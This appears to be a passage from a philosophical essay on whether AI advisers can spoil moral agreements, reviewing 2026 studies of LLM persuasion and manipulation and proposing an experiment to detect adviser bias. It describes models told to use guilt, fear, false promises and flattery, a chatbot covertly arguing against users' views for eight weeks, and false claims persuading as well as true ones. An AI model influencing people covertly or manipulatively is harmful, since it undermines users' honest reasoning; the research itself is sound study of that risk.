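An auditor might ask whether people ever meet critics the adviser hasn't coached. That is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to study similar ones with real AI systems. They can measure how much an adviser changes people's views and whether the verdict would have been different with another adviser, but not whether an agreement makes an act right. They also have to decide what to record as manipulation, and in doing so they usually side with some philosophers against others.

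### Counting techniques and counting converts

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, leaving them in what Noggle calls a faulty mental state. This definition combines the bypassing account with the Mistake Account and also requires intent.

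Each participant rated a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in half of these conversations. In the other half, they gave it the goal without telling it to use those techniques, and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

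The researchers counted techniques separately from changes of mind. A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. On policy questions, the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they won over, though both generally did better than the cards. On health, the version with instructions to manipulate converted more opponents than the other version. On finance, it strengthened more people's existing opinions but did not convert more opponents.

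Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with fewer changes of mind, while attacks on another group were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, how often a model uses manipulative techniques seems to be a poor guide to how often it changes people's minds.

The list of cues makes any appeal to guilt suspect, whatever the guilt is about. This is the blanket rule against guilt that a restricted constructivist might adopt, and an auditor could easily apply it to the hundred people's adviser. But the rule may affect the two histories differently. A true description of a slaughterhouse can easily sound like an appeal to guilt, while a fond description of a herding family probably contains none of the eight cues. If too many cues invalidated an agreement, we might reject history B and keep history A,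 although neither adviser said anything false.

Counting changes of mind doesn't assume any account of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call this measure "persuasive efficacy" because good arguments change minds too.

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, look for a wider range of techniques. They define manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses deliberation, which combines the bypassing account with the hidden-influence view. They ran 13 models through 1,000 invented scenarios and had an AI judge score each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including flattery, false urgency and feigned concessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4, which is about as capable, scored lower.

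The judge reads the model's private reasoning as well as what it tells the user, so two identical conversations could get different scores because the model's plans differed. This makes sense for finding dangerous models, but less sense for deciding which agreements count, as with the two owners who chose the same order for different reasons. The list also includes "perspectival subversion", in a category that covers reshaping how a user interprets reality. Stevenson's sympathetic man might therefore score highly for trying to get a cold man to see life differently.

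In CogManip, users' resistance fell as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of about −0.89, but another AI model, GPT-4o, played all the users. Akbulut and colleagues tested real people and found no such consistent relation between techniques and effects.

Lawmakers have tended to look at outcomes instead. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This is reasonable for a law, which shouldn't forbid every sly advertisement. But someone who changes her mind about hens suffers no significant harm herself, and counting the harm to the hens would require answering the moral question that agreement is supposed to settle.

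Developers including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI now mention manipulation or related ideas in their public documents. Suppose a developer tells its adviser never to bypass people's rational agency, and never to influence them in a way the adviser wouldn't be willing to disclose. The first rule faces the problem with thin and thick ideas of bypassing. The second is easier to follow because it doesn't require a theory of reason, but what an adviser is willing to disclose depends on its training. An adviser trained under the permissive standard *S*<sub>1</sub> would readily say that it puts the herders first for effect.

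### Fourteen minutes and eight weeks

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who are good at changing minds. In three of the four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

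| Persuader | Extra change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap to about 4 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a professional canvasser.

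The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

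This matters for history C because the hundred people probably wouldn't catch the lie about pigs on their own. If true information is an entry condition, someone outside the conversation has to check that the adviser meets it.

The experiments above used conversations about a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested covert persuasion by a chatbot that people used for ordinary purposes. The researchers built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot followed an instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Everyone else used the same chatbot without that instruction, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

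Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points. On a finer, three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to be statistically significant, and the open effect was 0.36.

The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to make its argument. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of its users never encountered the argument. More exposure did not seem to increase persuasion either. The people whose habits gave the chatbot the most opportunities heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The effect also showed no clear sign of growing from week to week.

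That is some reason to doubt that an egg company could change a whole country through casual remarks. But the hundred people discuss raising animals with their adviser for weeks, and Helen's evening conversations were about her own sanctuary. Both cases look more like the open conversation, repeated many times.

### Big effects and hidden ones

The size of a shift in opinion is a poor test of whether an influence spoils an agreement. People who learn for the first time how hens live may well move by 21 points, and they may be reflecting properly when they do. A cutoff of, say, 10 points would also count the open conversation about basic income as illegitimate, but not the eight covert weeks.

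A small effect can also have large consequences. If agreement requires 90 votes out of 100, and 89 people would have said yes anyway, an influence that raises support by one percentage point produces the agreement. On the constructivist view, that influence has helped to make an act right. Velez and colleagues make a similar point about close elections, although an election decides only who governs.

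Secrecy seems more relevant, since most people would object to the covert chatbot even though it persuaded hardly anyone. But hiding something can improve people's thinking. Doctors in a blind trial judge a drug's effects more accurately because they don't know which patients got it. An adviser might hide who wrote each argument about farming so that people wouldn't dismiss it because a farmer or a vegan had written it.

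Openness does not protect people either. Participants in the open conversation could see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still moved them 21 points. Hidden and open influence are also hard to separate in practice. Users of the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than other users rated theirs and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so some had evidently noticed something.

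### Chatbots that teach morals

Whether the government should pay everyone an income is partly an economic question. Some experiments from 2026 concern moral judgements more directly, and one of them is quite similar to histories A and B.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from consequences. They had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone, and a week later assigned each person at random to discuss the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots. They used the answers to calculate separate scores for how strongly each person leaned towards rules and towards consequences.

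People leaned more towards rules after talking to the rule-based chatbot, and more towards consequences after talking to the other one. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on consequences. Two weeks later, when everyone judged the dilemmas alone again, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Each chatbot openly argued from its own principles, which is a cruder intervention than choosing the order of true statements. But here, too, similar people who considered the same questions with different advisers came away with different moral outlooks.

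Lyu and colleagues take the lasting change as a sign that people had absorbed the arguments rather than just gone along with the chatbot. That seems plausible, but it doesn't help a constructivist choose between the groups, because both had absorbed what they heard.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 participants to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. On average, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and both changes were still there two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral topics.

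The result is striking but needs careful interpretation. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one next time, whoever they talk to, which would move ratings in the same directions as the chatbot did. Ratings in the comparison condition stayed stable, but they started near the middle of the scale, where this tendency would hardly show. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. They also infer that people were unaware of the influence, but they asked only whether people liked the chatbot and found it convincing, not whether it had been trying to change their minds.

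*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30% of its participants completely reversed a moral judgement after an AI model argued against it. No participants heard counterarguments from a person, so the reversals may have been due to the arguments rather than to their coming from an AI. This matters little to a constructivist, because an agreement that reverses whenever someone offers a good counterargument is fragile whoever offers it.

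### A check for histories A and B

Moral verdicts may depend on which AI adviser people happen to get, and an experiment can test whether a particular verdict does. Suppose we recruit 600 people to consider whether anyone may raise animals for food. We use three advisers from different developers, and people consider either herders first or a slaughterhouse first, which gives six groups of a hundred. People reflect separately, because if they talked to one another, one forceful speaker could sway a whole group.

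We also have to assign the advisers at random. If people chose their own adviser, we couldn't separate its influence from the opinions of the kind of person who chooses it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

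Suppose these are the percentages who say yes after three weeks:

| | Herders first | Slaughterhouse first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | 88 | 84 | 86 |
| Adviser 2 | 61 | 57 | 59 |
| Adviser 3 | 59 | 55 | 57 |

Order makes a difference of 4 points, which may well be chance, since the standard error with 300 people on each side is also about 4 points. Adviser 1's groups are 28 points above the rest, with a standard error of about 3.5. If we had used only adviser 1, we would have found something close to agreement in both orders and might have thought the verdict robust.

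Next, we tell people who owns their adviser, what it was trying to achieve and what the other groups heard, and let them hear the material again in the opposite order. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) explains why disclosure is informative. Rahij can let Sonja know that it is raining by telling her or by pointing out of the window. If he turns out to be a liar, she has reason to doubt what he told her, but not what she saw for herself. Similarly, someone who accepted the verdict on adviser 1's authority has reason to reconsider when she learns that a meat company owns the adviser, but someone who came to see the point for herself may not.

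The test isn't perfect, because an adviser that only points people to things they can see for themselves still chooses what they look at first, so people also need the chance to hear the material in the other order. Some may also overreact to the disclosure and reject good reasons because they dislike the company. Making the disclosure to half of each group straight away and to the other half only at the end would help separate its effect from that of the passage of time.

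Finally, we ask everyone again after about six months, without an adviser. The two weeks that Lyu and colleagues waited would be too short. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on political opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. By then, they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. People forget good arguments too, so fading doesn't prove that an influence was bad, and an influence as thorough as the one on Helen might never fade. We therefore check whether the gap between the groups closes. If adviser 1's groups drift down to about 58% once they are on their own, their near-agreement depended on staying in touch with it.

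A constructivist could then refuse to count any agreement that depends on one adviser. This non-procedural standard is modest, but it would also exclude the agreement of adviser 1's groups if adviser 1 explained things better than the others. The constructivist has no independent moral truth by which to recognise the better teacher.

### A bias that every adviser shares

The check works by comparing advisers, so it can't find anything they have in common. Let *v* be the percentage who would say yes without any adviser, *b* the effect that all the advisers share, and *d*<sub>i</sub> the further effect of adviser *i*. Then:

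> yes<sub>i</sub> = *v* + *b* + *d*<sub>i</sub>
>
> yes<sub>1</sub> − yes<sub>2</sub> = *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>

The shared effect *b* cancels out, however large it is. It could easily be large if developers train their systems on much the same text. The form of the technology may matter too. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that such systems invite people to experience their output as if an agent had produced it. If this makes people more trusting, it will do so with every adviser.

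A seventh group with no adviser would show how far each adviser moved people. Suppose 80% of its members say yes. Then adviser 1 moved people by only 6 points, while the two advisers that agreed with each other moved them by more than 20. We would have been wrong to treat adviser 1 as the manipulator just because it differed from the other two.

Blaming the other two would be just as hasty. People without an adviser may know very little about how hens live, which we can test with a factual quiz. If they do badly on it and advisers 2 and 3 taught people the facts, much of the difference may come from ordinary learning. If everyone has the facts right and the groups still disagree, comparing more votes won't show which group is biased. The seventh group has no special authority either, since its members weren't free of influence before the experiment.

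### Changing who is counted

Someone who wants a particular verdict may be able to get it without influencing anybody's reflection. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) examines proposals to give AI systems the combined values of society. He points out that the result depends on whose values count and how we measure and combine them, and that people can manipulate each of these. In his most extreme example, someone kills everybody who supports a rival view, so the combined values of everyone still alive match the killer's.

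Milder methods would work on the hundred people. Suppose that after careful reflection, 95% of people in farming towns and 60% of people in cities would say that raising animals for food is permissible. A panel with 50 members from each would produce about 78 votes in favour. A panel with 86 members from farming towns and 14 from cities would produce about 90. Every member of both panels could be well informed, free of pressure and have an impeccable adviser. Neither panel would involve manipulation under any of the accounts that treat it as something done to a person's mind.

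People can also exploit the way we measure opinions. Asking whether people may "raise animals for food" is likely to get a different answer from asking whether they may "kill animals that could have gone on living". Baum notes that if we ever gave AI systems a vote, someone could win by copying the software.

Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that changes society's combined values in the direction the actor wants. His definition therefore covers ethics teaching, which he considers good, and he concludes that designers need a separate standard for telling good manipulation from bad. They can't derive that standard from society's combined values, because it affects those values. This is the same problem as that of the two standards that approve themselves, except that it concerns who belongs to the group rather than how its members are influenced.

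He considers judging a manipulation by whether it improves the process's rule about who counts. By that test, extending the vote to women was a good manipulation. But killing one's opponents would be neutral if the rule is to count everyone alive, since the dead no longer qualify. To condemn the killing, we need a law against it or an ethical theory that doesn't depend on combining people's values.

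Constructivists who appeal to hypothetical agreement can avoid the worst of this problem, because they can count people who are dead or weren't invited. But they still have to say who belongs to the group *S* in Hussain's schema, and they can't leave that to the group's own agreement. The check with three advisers doesn't help here, because if the egg company had chosen all 600 people, they might have reached the same verdict with every adviser, in either order, and stood by it six months later.
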